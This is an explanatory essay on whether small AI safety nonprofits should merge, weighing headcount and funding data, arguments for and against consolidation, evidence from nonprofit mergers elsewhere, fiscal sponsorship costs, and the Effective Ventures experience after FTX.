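# Should small AI safety organizations merge?

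## How small are AI safety organizations, and who pays for them?

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, company teams, university groups and public bodies whose main work is reducing serious risks from AI. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, some study how to keep AI systems under human control, and others train researchers or advise governments. In 2025 there were roughly a hundred, with about 1,100 staff in total. Most of the independent nonprofits are tiny and get most of their philanthropic money from a few funders. Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research nonprofit, has complained about this pattern.

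People in AI safety disagree about whether the field would do better with fewer, larger organizations. Those who favor consolidation say that every five-person group needs its own director, board, accounts and fundraising, and that good staff get stuck in whichever group first hired them. Opponents reply that existing organizations can't grow fast enough to absorb the people and money now arriving, and that separate groups try more approaches. The argument is mostly about independent nonprofits, because a safety team inside Google DeepMind can't merge unless Google agrees, and a professor's lab belongs to a university.

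### Merger, umbrella organization, shared services

People often confuse three remedies for smallness. In a *merger*, two organizations become one, with a single board, management and budget. An *umbrella organization* is a legal body that houses several projects, each with its own leader and usually its own funding. With *shared services*, organizations stay legally separate but use a common provider for some of their operations (accounting, payroll, hiring, legal work, IT).

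Suppose two groups of five people each have a director and a part-time bookkeeper. If they merge, one director runs the group of ten and can drop one of the two research programs. Under an umbrella organization, both directors keep their jobs and programs, but a single legal entity employs everyone and signs the contracts. If the groups only share services, they remain separate employers with separate boards and save one bookkeeper. Any of these arrangements could therefore address duplicated bookkeeping, but the concern that the field has too many inexperienced directors is mainly an argument for merging.

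Real cases don't always fit one category. EA Funds, a charity project that runs four grantmaking funds, merged in July 2025 with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism community. Before the merger, EA Funds told its supporters that it would look much the same from the outside in the near term, and that its funds would keep raising and granting money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) provides shared services by managing research expenses for 26 research groups, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). But BERI also receives grants on behalf of projects such as the Oxford China Policy Lab. That is closer to *fiscal sponsorship*, in which an existing charity receives and manages money for a project that is not a charity itself.

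### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. In announcing the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had funded AI safety since 2015 and credited its achievements to its partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that it made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million. It gave over $1 billion to all causes that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

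Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the approximately $550 million in 2025 funding listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, was second, directing about $60 million. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses from public information, and the total counts some money twice because funders give to each other, so Coefficient Giving's share is only approximate. The bulletin also leaves out safety spending by AI companies, governments and investors, so it describes nonprofit funding much better than funding for the whole field.

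The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is smaller but reaches many of the groups in the merger debate. It organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators each specified how valuable an extra dollar would be to each applicant, and Tallinn specified how far to defer to each evaluator. An algorithm used those inputs to calculate grant sizes, which Tallinn could then adjust. SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants, compared with an original estimate of $10–20 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

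The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked at the smallest scale. EA Funds reported in August 2026 that the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. The average grant was a little over $40,000, compared with about $1.8 million for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025. The LTFF was the first funder of many organizations and projects.

The LTFF is closing. Its managers wanted to do other work, and they found that many of the grants they liked best created legal trouble for CEA, as one of them explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants and similar projects. Another $0.9 million, roughly, is a seed grant for the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which EA Funds launched to take over funding early-stage projects. TAIF has a new full-time team and expects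 to make grants typically below $150,000.

### Most organizations are tiny, but most people work in larger ones

The best public data on size come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). It lists every technical and non-technical AI safety organization he could find, with its founding year and estimated size in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work.

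The technical table has 69 rows, three of which are for groups that closed in 2024. That leaves 66 active groups, although the figure in the post's text is 67. The active rows sum to 604 FTEs, which matches the text, but the totals in the table's footer don't match its rows.

Of these 66 rows, five have 1 FTE, five have 2, eleven have 3, five have 4 and twelve have 5. Together, these 38 rows account for 128 of the 604 FTEs, or 21%. The median is 5, but a few much larger rows raise the mean to 9.2. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, the model-testing nonprofit METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. Fourteen rows have 15 or more FTEs and account for 347 of the total, or 57%.

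| Group of rows | Rows | FTEs | Median FTEs | Rows with 5 or fewer (share of FTEs) | Rows with 6–14 (share of FTEs) | Rows with 15 or more (share of FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, active | 66 | 604 | 5 | 38 (21%) | 14 (21%) | 14 (57%) |
| Technical, independent nonprofits only | 32 | 258 | 5 | 20 (26%) | 5 (17%) | 7 (57%) |
| Non-technical | 45 | 489 | 8 | 19 (15%) | 14 (28%) | 12 (57%) |

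The non-technical table lists policy, governance and advocacy groups, which are somewhat larger. Five active organizations appear in both tables, which makes some of them look smaller than they are. Epoch AI, a forecasting group, has 5 FTEs in one table and 20 in the other. Combining the tables, and the two entries for each of those five, gives 106 organizations with 1,093 FTEs. The 54 organizations with five FTEs or fewer employ 17% of the staff.

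The table's middle row matters most for the merger debate. McAleese's data has no column for legal form, so sorting the organizations takes some judgment. Removing company teams and startups, university groups, two government bodies and one researcher who works alone leaves about 32 organizations, which look much like the full set. The legal form of four very small ones (Cadenza Labs, Contramont Research, Formation Research and Simplex) is hard to determine, but the median is still 5 without them.

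The 20 smallest nonprofits have 66 FTEs in total, about twice as many as METR. This limits how much of the field's labor the smallest groups could be wasting. It doesn't settle whether they should merge, since a better manager might help each of those 66 people a lot, and a bad merger might do a lot of harm.

At least 11 of these 32 nonprofits also share a donor, who chose to support them in a single round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations. For four of the 11, the money went to a different charity. These four are the Meaning Alignment Institute, Compassion in Machine Learning, the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group, and CORAL, a two-person group working on the theory of agents, whose grant went to the sponsor Ashgro. All four have five FTEs or fewer. A small headcount is therefore poor evidence of duplicated overhead, because some of the smallest groups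 have already handed part of their operations to another organization.

### How far to trust the numbers

McAleese found organizations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then estimated their headcounts from their websites. The estimates are round numbers. Twelve of the 66 active technical organizations are listed with exactly 5 FTEs, the most a "tiny" organization can have, and some of them may really have six or seven people. Reclassifying all twelve would reduce the number of tiny organizations from 38 to 26, still about two in five of the total.

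People who work in the field found both undercounts and overcounts. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at Berkeley, estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 in the table, and said that many Chinese groups were missing. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed FTEs did relevant work. McAleese's tables also omit Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group that has 34 employees according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*.

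It's hard to say which way these errors push the median. Large organizations are easier to find, so the missing ones are probably mostly small, and adding them would lower the median. Correcting undercounts of staff at the large organizations already listed wouldn't change the median, but it would raise the share of people who work in large teams. With either correction, there would still be many tiny groups and a few much larger ones that employ most of the staff.

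### Are organizations getting smaller?

McAleese also fitted growth curves to the data for 2010 to 2025. The number of technical organizations grew by 24% a year and the number of technical FTEs by 21%. Taken at face value, these rates mean the average organization shrank by about 2.4% a year (1.21 / 1.24 ≈ 0.976), which could support the view that the field is fragmenting.

It's weak evidence, though, because McAleese built the curves from one headcount per organization, the 2025 one, and applied it to every year since the organization's founding, so no organization in the model ever grows. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as having 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it started. The gap between the two rates therefore reflects only that younger organizations were smaller in 2025 than older ones, as we'd expect even if every organization grew steadily. The dataset's 20 active technical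 rows with a founding year of 2024 or 2025 have a median of 3 FTEs, and the 46 older ones have a median of 7.

The data also have a survivorship problem. The technical table includes only three closed groups, with 5 to 10 FTEs each. Small projects that started in, say, 2018 and folded two years later have mostly left no trace, so the earlier field looks less fragmented than it was. For non-technical organizations, the growth rates in organizations and FTEs are both about 30%, so there is no gap to explain. A proper test would need headcounts for the same organizations in two years.

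A better dataset may be on the way. In spring 2026 MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, paid a contractor to find every organization in the field and estimate its headcount and annual spending. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results later in the year, but as of early December no report seems to be out. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* are available, and they are mainly useful for explaining why such counts are difficult. One person held senior positions at four organizations, because funders often become leaders or advisers of the groups they support. Headcounts also leave out contractors. Many websites turned out to be the work of one person who wrote a mission statement and did nothing further, and including them in a census would make the typical AI safety organization look even smaller.

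## Would merging make the work better?

Gooen argued for fewer, larger organizations in a June 2023 forum post about effective altruism, the movement from which many AI safety groups came. He wrote that a few funders supplied most of the movement's money but spread it across many small nonprofits and independent researchers. He wanted more mergers, more spending on management, and an end to the assumption that organizations must stay below about 20 people, though he didn't want one central body.

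His premise about funders holds for AI safety, given Coefficient Giving's share of the funding. Other parts of his case apply less well. An event organizer can switch conferences in a week, but a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks can't easily take over a project on export controls. AI safety also has larger employers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the company safety teams, where some junior people can get the training that Gooen thinks tiny groups don't provide.

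### Moving people between projects

In a large organization, a manager can staff a new project with people from existing teams. Gooen's example is Amazon Prime, whose first version took under two months, largely because Jeff Bezos could quickly reassign the right staff. Nobody has that authority across a dozen separate nonprofits. Their directors are especially hard to move because many personally hold the relationships with funders.

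Employees have a similar problem. Someone at a five-person group who wants to try another team often has to quit and apply elsewhere, which Gooen says can take two to six months or more.

How much a merger would help depends on how similar the groups' work is. Two groups that both test models for dangerous abilities could usefully lend each other engineers, but groups with unrelated research programs would gain much less. One commenter, who runs a small health charity in Uganda, thought rigidity about what an organization works on was more often good than bad, because an organization that spends years on one problem gets better at solving it.

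Giving managers more flexibility can also make jobs less secure. Another commenter described a two-person nonprofit with a one-year grant and six months of reserves. Its jobs are fairly safe for 18 months because the money must be spent on the nonprofit's stated mission, whereas a large organization could decide halfway through that the project was no longer worth staffing. Gooen wasn't persuaded, because he could think of few people whom the larger effective altruist organizations had laid off.

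### Operations, boards and slow closures

Gooen spent months choosing accountants and setting up payments for QURI, his research group, which then had two people. Every founder who does this has to learn work that someone else already knows how to do, and some learn it badly.

This is a real problem, but small organizations can also avoid it without merging. QURI got help by becoming a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a larger research organization. Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started the AI safety group Apollo Research, wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that he no longer expected operations to be a bottleneck. He had found plenty of outside help and good operations staff who wanted to enter the field.

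Board oversight is harder to outsource. In a large organization, most supervision is done by full-time managers who have some training and bosses of their own. In a tiny nonprofit, the director answers only to a board, whose members are usually unpaid, treat the role as a side project, and often owe their seats to the team they oversee. Gooen thinks that founding a new group because nobody has time to manage it just replaces the need for a good manager with the need for a good board.

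A merged organization still has a board, though, and the board's mistakes would affect more work. In "More Centralisation?", a forum thread on the same subject, one critic pointed to a series of accusations about badly run organizations in the movement and argued that larger ones would give incompetent leaders more power. David Nash, who started the thread, replied that many small organizations are badly run too, and that people who disagree with one large employer have few others to join. He thought a single organization of 1,000 people would probably be the worst option. He preferred 20 organizations of about 50 people each, but almost no technical AI safety organization is that large.

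Gooen's last complaint is that small nonprofits are slow to shut down. A large organization can close a project quickly and keep its good staff. A small nonprofit applies for funding, waits two to six months, hears that it "isn't a fit", and tries one or two more funders before it lays anyone off. Some groups survive for a long time on very little money after most of the staff have left or lost confidence. Gooen had rarely heard a funder tell a group to shut down.

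Funders could fix much of this by being blunter. It's also unclear whether large organizations end poor projects sooner. Peter Wildeford, who was running Rethink Priorities, guessed that big organizations keep poor projects going because of inertia and internal politics, and that small ones may close more easily.

Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit that runs several AI safety programs, is a mild example. Its co-director Joe Hardie told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that one program, Safe AI London, had become mainly a website and a newsletter while the team concentrated on its other programs. Safe AI London faded, as Gooen says small nonprofits do, but nobody had to maintain a separate legal entity for it.

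### What gets harder as a group grows

Joel Tan, who founded a small research group, thought Gooen had overlooked motivation. Tan said founders and early employees work far harder because the organization feels like theirs. Gooen answered that this depends on the alternative. He would be less motivated inside a mediocre organization, but would happily run QURI inside a good one that gave him resources and some freedom. He had liked much about Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where he began the work, and he found running a tiny remote team isolating.

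Coordination is a more general problem. Merging two groups of five raises the number of pairs of colleagues from 20 to 45. Most of those pairs never need to talk, but decisions that affect everyone take longer. A commenter on *There should be more AI safety orgs* once thought that existing groups should hire more people instead. After talking to staff at several of them, the commenter concluded that growth saves less overhead than it seems to, slows changes of direction, and ties each team's reputation to that of the others.

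A former Rethink Priorities researcher described that last effect from experience. As the organization grew, it had more reputation to lose, so minor articles needed more checking than they were worth and some preliminary findings were never published.

In "Recursive Middle Manager Hell", the LessWrong writer Raemon argues that each stage of growth leaves an organization with a bit less contact with reality and a bit more incentive to make things look good. Raemon accepts large organizations for doing fairly simple tasks at scale, but thinks AI alignment groups can't tolerate these effects, because they already get so little feedback on whether their work is helping. This is a good argument against a 500-person alignment nonprofit, but a much weaker one against growing from five people to 15, which might not add a layer of management.

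Money may matter more than size. A manager of a small organization in Australia compared ten groups that each hire one researcher for six months with a single group that gets the same total funding. The single group could employ five people for a year and reassign work when someone falls ill.

That only works if the grants allow it. If each donor restricts a grant to one project, the merged organization can't freely move people between projects, and it still has to worry about renewals. It could end up with the payroll of a large organization and the short, narrow grants of a small one. Wildeford said that most funders, Coefficient Giving excepted, don't make the multi-year commitments that a large organization needs. So a merger between two Coefficient Giving grantees is more likely to deliver what Gooen wants than a merger between groups that depend on small one-year grants.

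### Apple against Y Combinator

Gooen questioned the view that small teams are more efficient, as startups are supposed to be, by comparing startups with Apple. Between 2005 and 2023, all the companies that had come through the startup program Y Combinator reached a combined value of $600 billion. Apple's value alone grew from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion over the same period.

The comparison doesn't show much, because Gooen picked Apple knowing how well it had done. Someone choosing a large American company in 2005 might have picked General Electric or Citigroup, and both were worth far less by 2023. The comparison also ignores each company's starting value. Ben West, another commenter, calculated that Airbnb had grown about 46,000-fold from its valuation when Y Combinator invested, against about 90-fold for Apple. But Airbnb was also picked in hindsight. West had better evidence from an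 earlier analysis, in which he found that Y Combinator companies as a group grew substantially faster than the S&P 500. He agreed with Gooen that startups aren't "far more efficient", but thought they might be a bit more efficient on average.

A company's market value isn't a good measure of useful research anyway. One reply cited a 2023 paper by Akcigit and Goldschlag, who found that inventors hired by an established firm earned 12.6% more than those hired by a young one, while their innovative output fell by 6 to 11%. Gooen was suspicious of the figure, because large firms could decentralize if that were more profitable, and because their inventions may reach more people. In any case, even if all the smallest AI safety nonprofits merged, the result would be nothing like Apple.

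### Would merging reduce the number of approaches?

The best reason to have many groups is that nobody knows which research will keep advanced AI under control. Suppose five groups each pursue a different approach, and each approach has a 10% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A merged group that put everyone on the most promising approach would have to raise that approach's chance from 10% to over 41% to do better.

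That calculation depends heavily on the five approaches being independent. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, they fail together, and four of them add almost nothing. Efficiency can also matter more than it first appears. A project with ten steps, each 80% likely to succeed, has an 11% chance of succeeding overall. If better management raises each step to 85%, the overall chance rises to 20%.

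Separate groups also protect ideas from a single manager's veto. If a competent manager wrongly rejects a good idea half of the time, five groups considering it independently will all reject it only about 3% of the time. But having more groups also makes it more likely that one of them will make a harmful mistake. If each of five groups has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing something dangerous, there's a 41% chance that at least one will. This is a version of the *unilateralist's curse*, in which any group can act alone, so the one that most underestimates the danger decides for everybody. A commenter on *There should be more AI safety orgs* therefore wanted sub-organizations fully subordinate to a few main ones, with limited access to hazardous information. A veto is worth having over hazardous work, but much less so over cheap exploratory research.

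One critic in the "More Centralisation?" thread added that mergers make donations less informative. Suppose one organization runs programs A and B, and another runs C and D. A gift to the first rules out only 4 of the 24 possible rankings of the four programs, those that put both C and D above both A and B. If each organization ran a single program, the gift would rule out half of the possible rankings. This matters less in AI safety, where a professional grantmaker can ask about each program and restrict a grant to one.

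Against the diversity argument, Gooen argues that a large organization can house independent teams, as many corporate research labs do. Arcadia Impact has separate programs for technical research, engineering and governance. Kairos, another nonprofit, runs both a research mentorship program and the support program for student groups described in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Gooen also doubts that separate organizations are as independent as they look. He asks how different two organizations with the same funder are from two projects within one organization.

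How much a merger reduces the diversity of approaches depends on what happens to a team when the head of the organization thinks its approach is wrong. The loss is small if the team has its own restricted grant, can publish without permission and can leave with its staff and money. But a manager who can't redirect the team's people or money also lacks most of the flexibility that was Gooen's main reason for merging, so supporters of a merger can't claim both diversity and flexibility in full.

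Someone could partly test whether today's separate groups provide diversity by collecting the projects that one major funder declined and another supported, and seeing how they turned out. If a good share of the field's best work came from these projects, separate organizations with separate donors are probably worth the overhead. If almost none did, the funders' shared judgment is already effectively a single veto, and merging would change little.

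### Naming the mergers

Angelina Li, who had commented on a draft of Gooen's post, asked supporters of consolidation to take a list of organizations, set a timer for ten minutes, and propose actual mergers. Li tried this and came up with a few ideas for animal welfare and regional fundraising groups but none for AI safety. Li found reasonable mergers harder to think of than expected. Policy groups may not want a public association with one another, some groups exist because they disagree with a similar one, and some organizations are only one or two people trying out a service.

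Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that Li's list left out most of the small AI groups. He named 14 he would think about: ARC, Redwood Research, Conjecture, Ought, FAR AI, Aligned AI, Apart, Apollo, Epoch, the Center for AI Safety, BlueDot, Ashgro, AI Safety Support and Orthogonal. He noted that some weren't especially small.

No one in the discussion then proposed merging any two of the 14 organizations. Gooen thought that many organizations could consolidate, but was reluctant to name any because their staff would be upset. At least two of the 14 have since separated part of their work into a new organization. Ought created a company, Elicit, in September 2023, then sold its intellectual property and transferred most of its staff to the new company, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. FAR AI housed the Safe AI Forum, which runs international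 dialogues between scientists, from 2023 until the project became an independent nonprofit. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* says that both sides always intended the arrangement to be temporary.

Web searches in December 2026 found no mergers, acquisitions or failed merger talks between AI safety nonprofits from 2024 to 2026. The searches may have missed some mergers, since two five-person groups could merge without attracting much notice.

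The closest case is the merger of EA Funds, which then included the LTFF, with CEA. Both were already projects of the same charity, Effective Ventures, which was winding down, so by leaving together they had to set up only one set of legal entities. EA Funds had an eight-figure turnover and made grants in many countries with only two full-time employees, while CEA was building a finance, legal and operations team. This fits Gooen's point about operations well.

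EA Funds also acknowledged drawbacks. The merger would take up CEA's attention and could make it harder for projects that compete with CEA to get money, and the move out of Effective Ventures required a two-month pause in processing new grants. CEA and EA Funds had been one project from 2017 to 2020 and had separated so that each could focus. The merger also did not solve the legal problems that helped to close the LTFF, though it may not have caused them, since Effective Ventures had reviewed the fund's grants too.

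### What happens when other nonprofits merge

Nonprofits rarely merge. Among organizations with budgets above $50 million, nonprofits merged at a tenth of the rate of similarly sized companies, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *One in Five Charities Considering Mergers to Help Survive Hard Economic Times*. The two main causes of mergers were financial distress and leadership crises. Financial distress should be less common in a field whose funding is growing, which may partly explain why so few AI safety organizations have merged.

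Bridgespan (2014), a nonprofit consultancy, found that some mergers that might have made financial and strategic sense fell through over who would sit on the board, which senior staff would stay, and whose name would survive. A company can offer a large payout to an executive who would lose power, but Gooen admits that this is harder to arrange in a charity.

*Mergers as a Strategy for Success* (Haider, Cooper and Maktoufi, 2016) is the most detailed study of completed mergers. It identified 60 nonprofit mergers in the Chicago area from 2004 to 2014 that fit its criteria, and selected 25 that varied in size, location and mission. It drew on more than 100 interviews with board members and executives, usually from both sides of the merger. In 22 of the 25 mergers (88%), interviewees from both sides felt that the organization was better off afterward.

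That's encouraging, but the researchers interviewed the leaders who had carried out the mergers, not program staff or clients, and they make no claim about cause. A consultancy that specializes in nonprofit restructuring commissioned the work. The researchers also examined four mergers that didn't go through but left them out of the 25, so the 88% isn't the success rate for organizations that start merger talks.

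In 80% of the cases the two organizations had already worked together, and in 60% the one being acquired had started the discussion, which is very different from a funder pushing two reluctant groups together. Many of the acquirers were also much larger than their partners. In one case, a charity with a $16 million budget took over one with $500,000. In one of the cases closest in scale to AI safety nonprofits, Working in the Schools, a literacy charity with a $1.4 million budget, took over the programs of Boundless Readers, which had a budget of about $500,000.

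Almost all the Chicago mergers had difficulty retaining staff. A hospice with hundreds of employees can replace a few who leave, but if a five-person research group loses two people after merging, it may no longer be able to do the research the merger was meant to improve.

Nonprofit Quarterly's *Creating Fertile Soil for the Merger Option* (2012) describes a Minnesota study in which the consultancy MAP for Nonprofits and Wilder Research interviewed 201 leaders from 41 mergers completed between 1999 and 2010. For the 21 mergers with complete tax records, the researchers also compared finances in the year of the merger with those three years later. Total expenses rose in 67% of these cases, and across the group expenses and revenue both grew by 8%. This gives little support to the idea that mergers cut costs. It doesn't show that merging wastes money, because the organizations may have been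 providing more services and the study had no comparison group.

Contributions and grants fell in 52% of those cases, although the total across the group rose by 9%. Adrian Sargeant and Elaine Jay, then at Henley Management College in England, found one reason why contributions might fall after a merger. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Incredible Shrinking Donor Base*, donors who had supported both charities generally gave the new one only as much as they had given each before, so someone who had given $100 to each would now give $100 in total.

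AI safety groups often share donors, so a similar drop could cost them a lot. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators might avoid causing one. They estimate what an extra dollar would achieve, which should lead them to give a merged group more than either group received before, though no merger has yet tested this.

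## Can an umbrella organization give the benefits without a merger?

An umbrella organization can give some of the benefits of a merger. Most small AI safety groups that join one do so through fiscal sponsorship, in which the sponsor takes over much of their paperwork and leaves the research to them. Founders like this arrangement, but it also means that many of Gooen's complaints about small groups still apply.

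### How a project joins, runs and leaves

A group with staff will usually want *comprehensive* sponsorship, also called "Model A". Suppose five researchers have won a $750,000 grant but have no charity to receive it. They sign an agreement with a sponsor, and their project legally becomes one of the sponsor's programs. All five become the sponsor's employees. The funder pays the sponsor, which takes a fee and holds the rest for the project. The sponsor also runs payroll, signs contracts and files tax returns. Their leader still directs the research, chooses whom to hire and raises the next grant.

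The sponsor has final legal authority over all of this, though. *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), from Northeastern University School of Law, gives the example of a community garden. If the sponsor dislikes the garden's direction, the sponsor's board can change it. A sponsor can't simply sign this power away, because it could lose its tax exemption if a project spends money on something that isn't charitable.

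Sponsors promise founders a lot of freedom. Rethink Priorities says that founders keep their autonomy and decision-making authority. The limits are mostly on spending, contracts and travel, where a project has to follow the sponsor's policies and may need approval. The rules for US charities also limit policy groups. Ashgro's *FAQs* rule out support for election candidates and allow only limited work to influence legislation.

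Researchers should also check who will own their code and data. Superbloom, which sponsors public-interest technology projects, owns the projects' intellectual property unless otherwise agreed in writing (Superbloom, 2026).

A lighter version, "Model C", keeps the two organizations separate. The sponsor accepts donations and passes them on as grants, while the project employs its own staff and carries most of its own legal risk. Model C costs 4–9% of revenue, compared with 10–15% for Model A, according to Northeastern University School of Law, but the project has to run its own payroll and accounts.

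A project that wants to leave a Model A sponsor has to form a new charity or find another sponsor. The new organization has to hire the staff, and the old sponsor has to transfer the contracts and unspent money, which legally belong to the sponsor. It's much easier to agree on the terms of leaving before joining. Apollo Research and Epoch both started under Rethink Priorities and later left.

Sponsors sometimes end their programs. Rethink Charity decided to wind down its sponsorship program in 2022, partly because it thought other sponsors could do the job as well for a similar price. Financial trouble at a sponsor is worse for its projects than a planned closure, because the sponsor legally owns their money.

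### What sponsors charge

Four sponsors that take AI safety projects published terms in 2025 or 2026. The last column of the table shows what the five-person group above would pay each sponsor if it raised and spent $750,000 a year.

| Sponsor | Fee | Terms | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5–10% of revenue | AI safety projects, including temporary ones | $37,500–$75,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | Spending of at least $100,000 a year | About $50,000 |
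| SparkWell | 7% of funds raised | Project leaves within 6, 12 or 24 months | $52,500 |
| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | Can also run hiring rounds and events | From $105,000 |

SparkWell, a program of the nonprofit Anti Entropy, is designed for projects that want to become independent. It includes monthly check-ins and mentoring. AI Safety Brazil was one of its first projects, on the 24-month track. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes a more basic service, in which a nonprofit that also does its own AI governance research handles the money and the filings while the project recruits and manages its own team.

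The group could instead set up its own charity and hire someone half-time to run operations. If a full-time salary is $90,000 and benefits and payroll taxes add 20%, the half-time position would cost $54,000 a year. An outside accountant, insurance, software and occasional legal advice would add $20,000, bringing the total to $74,000 a year, or 9.9% of the budget.

On these assumptions, a 7% sponsor costs the group a little over $20,000 a year less than the part-time hire, a 10% sponsor costs about the same, and a 14% sponsor costs about $31,000 more. The comparison depends heavily on the group's budget, because a percentage fee grows with every grant, while a group's accounts don't get much harder when its researchers get a raise. A 7% fee exceeds the hire's $74,000 cost once the group raises about $1.06 million a year, and a 14% fee exceeds it at about $530,000.

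The comparison is a bit unfair to Rethink Priorities, which provides more for the money. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* lists help with visas, budgets, grant applications and performance reviews. By the end of 2025 its five-person team had brought 114 people into sponsored projects, 42 of whom it had recruited itself, which a half-time bookkeeper couldn't have done. But a group that isn't hiring, and whose staff don't need visas, would be paying for services it hardly uses.

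Whether the fee is a percentage of revenue or of spending also matters. If a two-year grant arrives all at once, a sponsor that charges on revenue can take its whole fee in the first year, while one that charges on spending collects it gradually. If the project closes early and returns half of the money, the sponsor that charges on spending has taken no fee on that half. The one that charges on revenue might not refund its fee, so a project should ask.

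These prices are ordinary for nonprofits in general. Superbloom charges 10% on the first $500,000 of a project's yearly income and 7% above that, with a higher rate for government grants. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* sets a 15% fee for Model A projects that join after June 2026. Tides Center charges 9%, and says that a well-run independent nonprofit spends 20–30% of its revenue on administration and overhead. Comparing those two figures probably overstates the savings from sponsorship, because Tides is selling the service and overhead usually includes things like rent and fundraising that a sponsored project still has to pay for.

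Getting a place with a sponsor may be harder than paying for it. Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest by the end of 2025 and supported 15 projects. Some applicants probably lost interest or were a poor fit, so this isn't a true acceptance rate, but a sponsor may not have room for a new group. The smallest groups may not need a sponsor, because a US nonprofit that expects to receive no more than $50,000 a year can apply for tax-exempt status on a short form.

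### Which complaints it answers

Sponsorship clearly helps with operations and legal status. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research group Timaeus, says in Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* that Ashgro, the group's sponsor, handles much of its administration efficiently. His testimonial appears on the sponsor's own website, so it's weak evidence of quality, but Ashgro almost certainly does the work.

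Gooen's group, QURI, is a better example because it was already set up as an independent organization when it moved under Rethink Priorities. He didn't want to hire an operations person, even part-time. If the person who handles QURI's operations leaves, Rethink Priorities has to find a replacement. He also expected the sponsor to object, or to drop QURI, if QURI did anything improper with money. He thought sponsorship could set a minimum standard for a group's operations and basic policies, but that it didn't help much with strategy.

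An umbrella organization helps even less with research management. Some sponsors coach project leaders or train managers, but none of the four offers to tell a team that its experiments are badly designed or that it should work on something else. A sponsor that did this would take on much of a research director's job and would need staff who understood each project's field.

Moving staff between projects under one sponsor is slightly easier because they share an employer, so a transfer needs less paperwork. But each leader still picks their own team, and each grant still pays for a particular project. Nobody at the sponsor is responsible for noticing when an engineer on one project would be more useful on another.

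Weak projects also tend to continue for as long as they have funding. Closing one saves having to dissolve a separate charity, but a sponsor that relies on percentage fees loses income when a project closes, so it has little financial reason to suggest closure. Staff usually aren't protected either, because most sponsors expect each project to raise its own money, including for salaries.

An organizer of AI Safety Camp, a research program, thought this division was roughly right. The organizer wanted fewer legal and administrative bodies, each serving more projects, but not fewer bosses, each directing more people. In the organizer's experience, small teams that could start things without asking a boss got far more done. That view supports having more sponsors, but sponsorship would do little if the main problem is inexperienced directors, because it leaves nearly all of them in place.

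### Effective Ventures after FTX

The most serious drawback of sharing a legal entity is that a lawsuit or scandal at one project can hurt all the others. This happened to Effective Ventures (EV), the charity that housed CEA and EA Funds, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. A court later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

EV was two charities, one British and one American, which together housed around a dozen projects. These included the career advice service 80,000 Hours and two AI safety organizations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and BlueDot Impact. The charities' combined budget exceeded $100 million, yet neither had a chief executive, and in mid-2022 they shared one in-house lawyer. FTX and its foundation had given EV money, and two EV trustees held positions at the foundation. Some projects had spent money that the foundation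 had promised but not yet paid.

The two charities settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate for $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022, according to *EV updates* by Zachary Robinson (2023), who was then running the American charity. A law firm's investigation found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud, but the investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

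The settlement did less damage to the other projects than one might expect, because all of the money came either from FTX or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported using their money for it. The restrictions on what people could say and do had much wider effects. For several months, staff at every project needed central approval for public statements about FTX. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, had to halt its pledge drive. Its director said the board had made a conservative rule and didn't have time to review exceptions.

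In December 2023 EV announced that all of its projects would leave, as most of them wanted to. Jeff Kaufman, commenting on the announcement, thought the projects had run so independently that they gained little from a shared entity. They also differed greatly in how much legal risk they were willing to take, so one policy would be too cautious for some or too risky for others. A part-time volunteer board couldn't properly oversee so many projects, each with its own chief executive.

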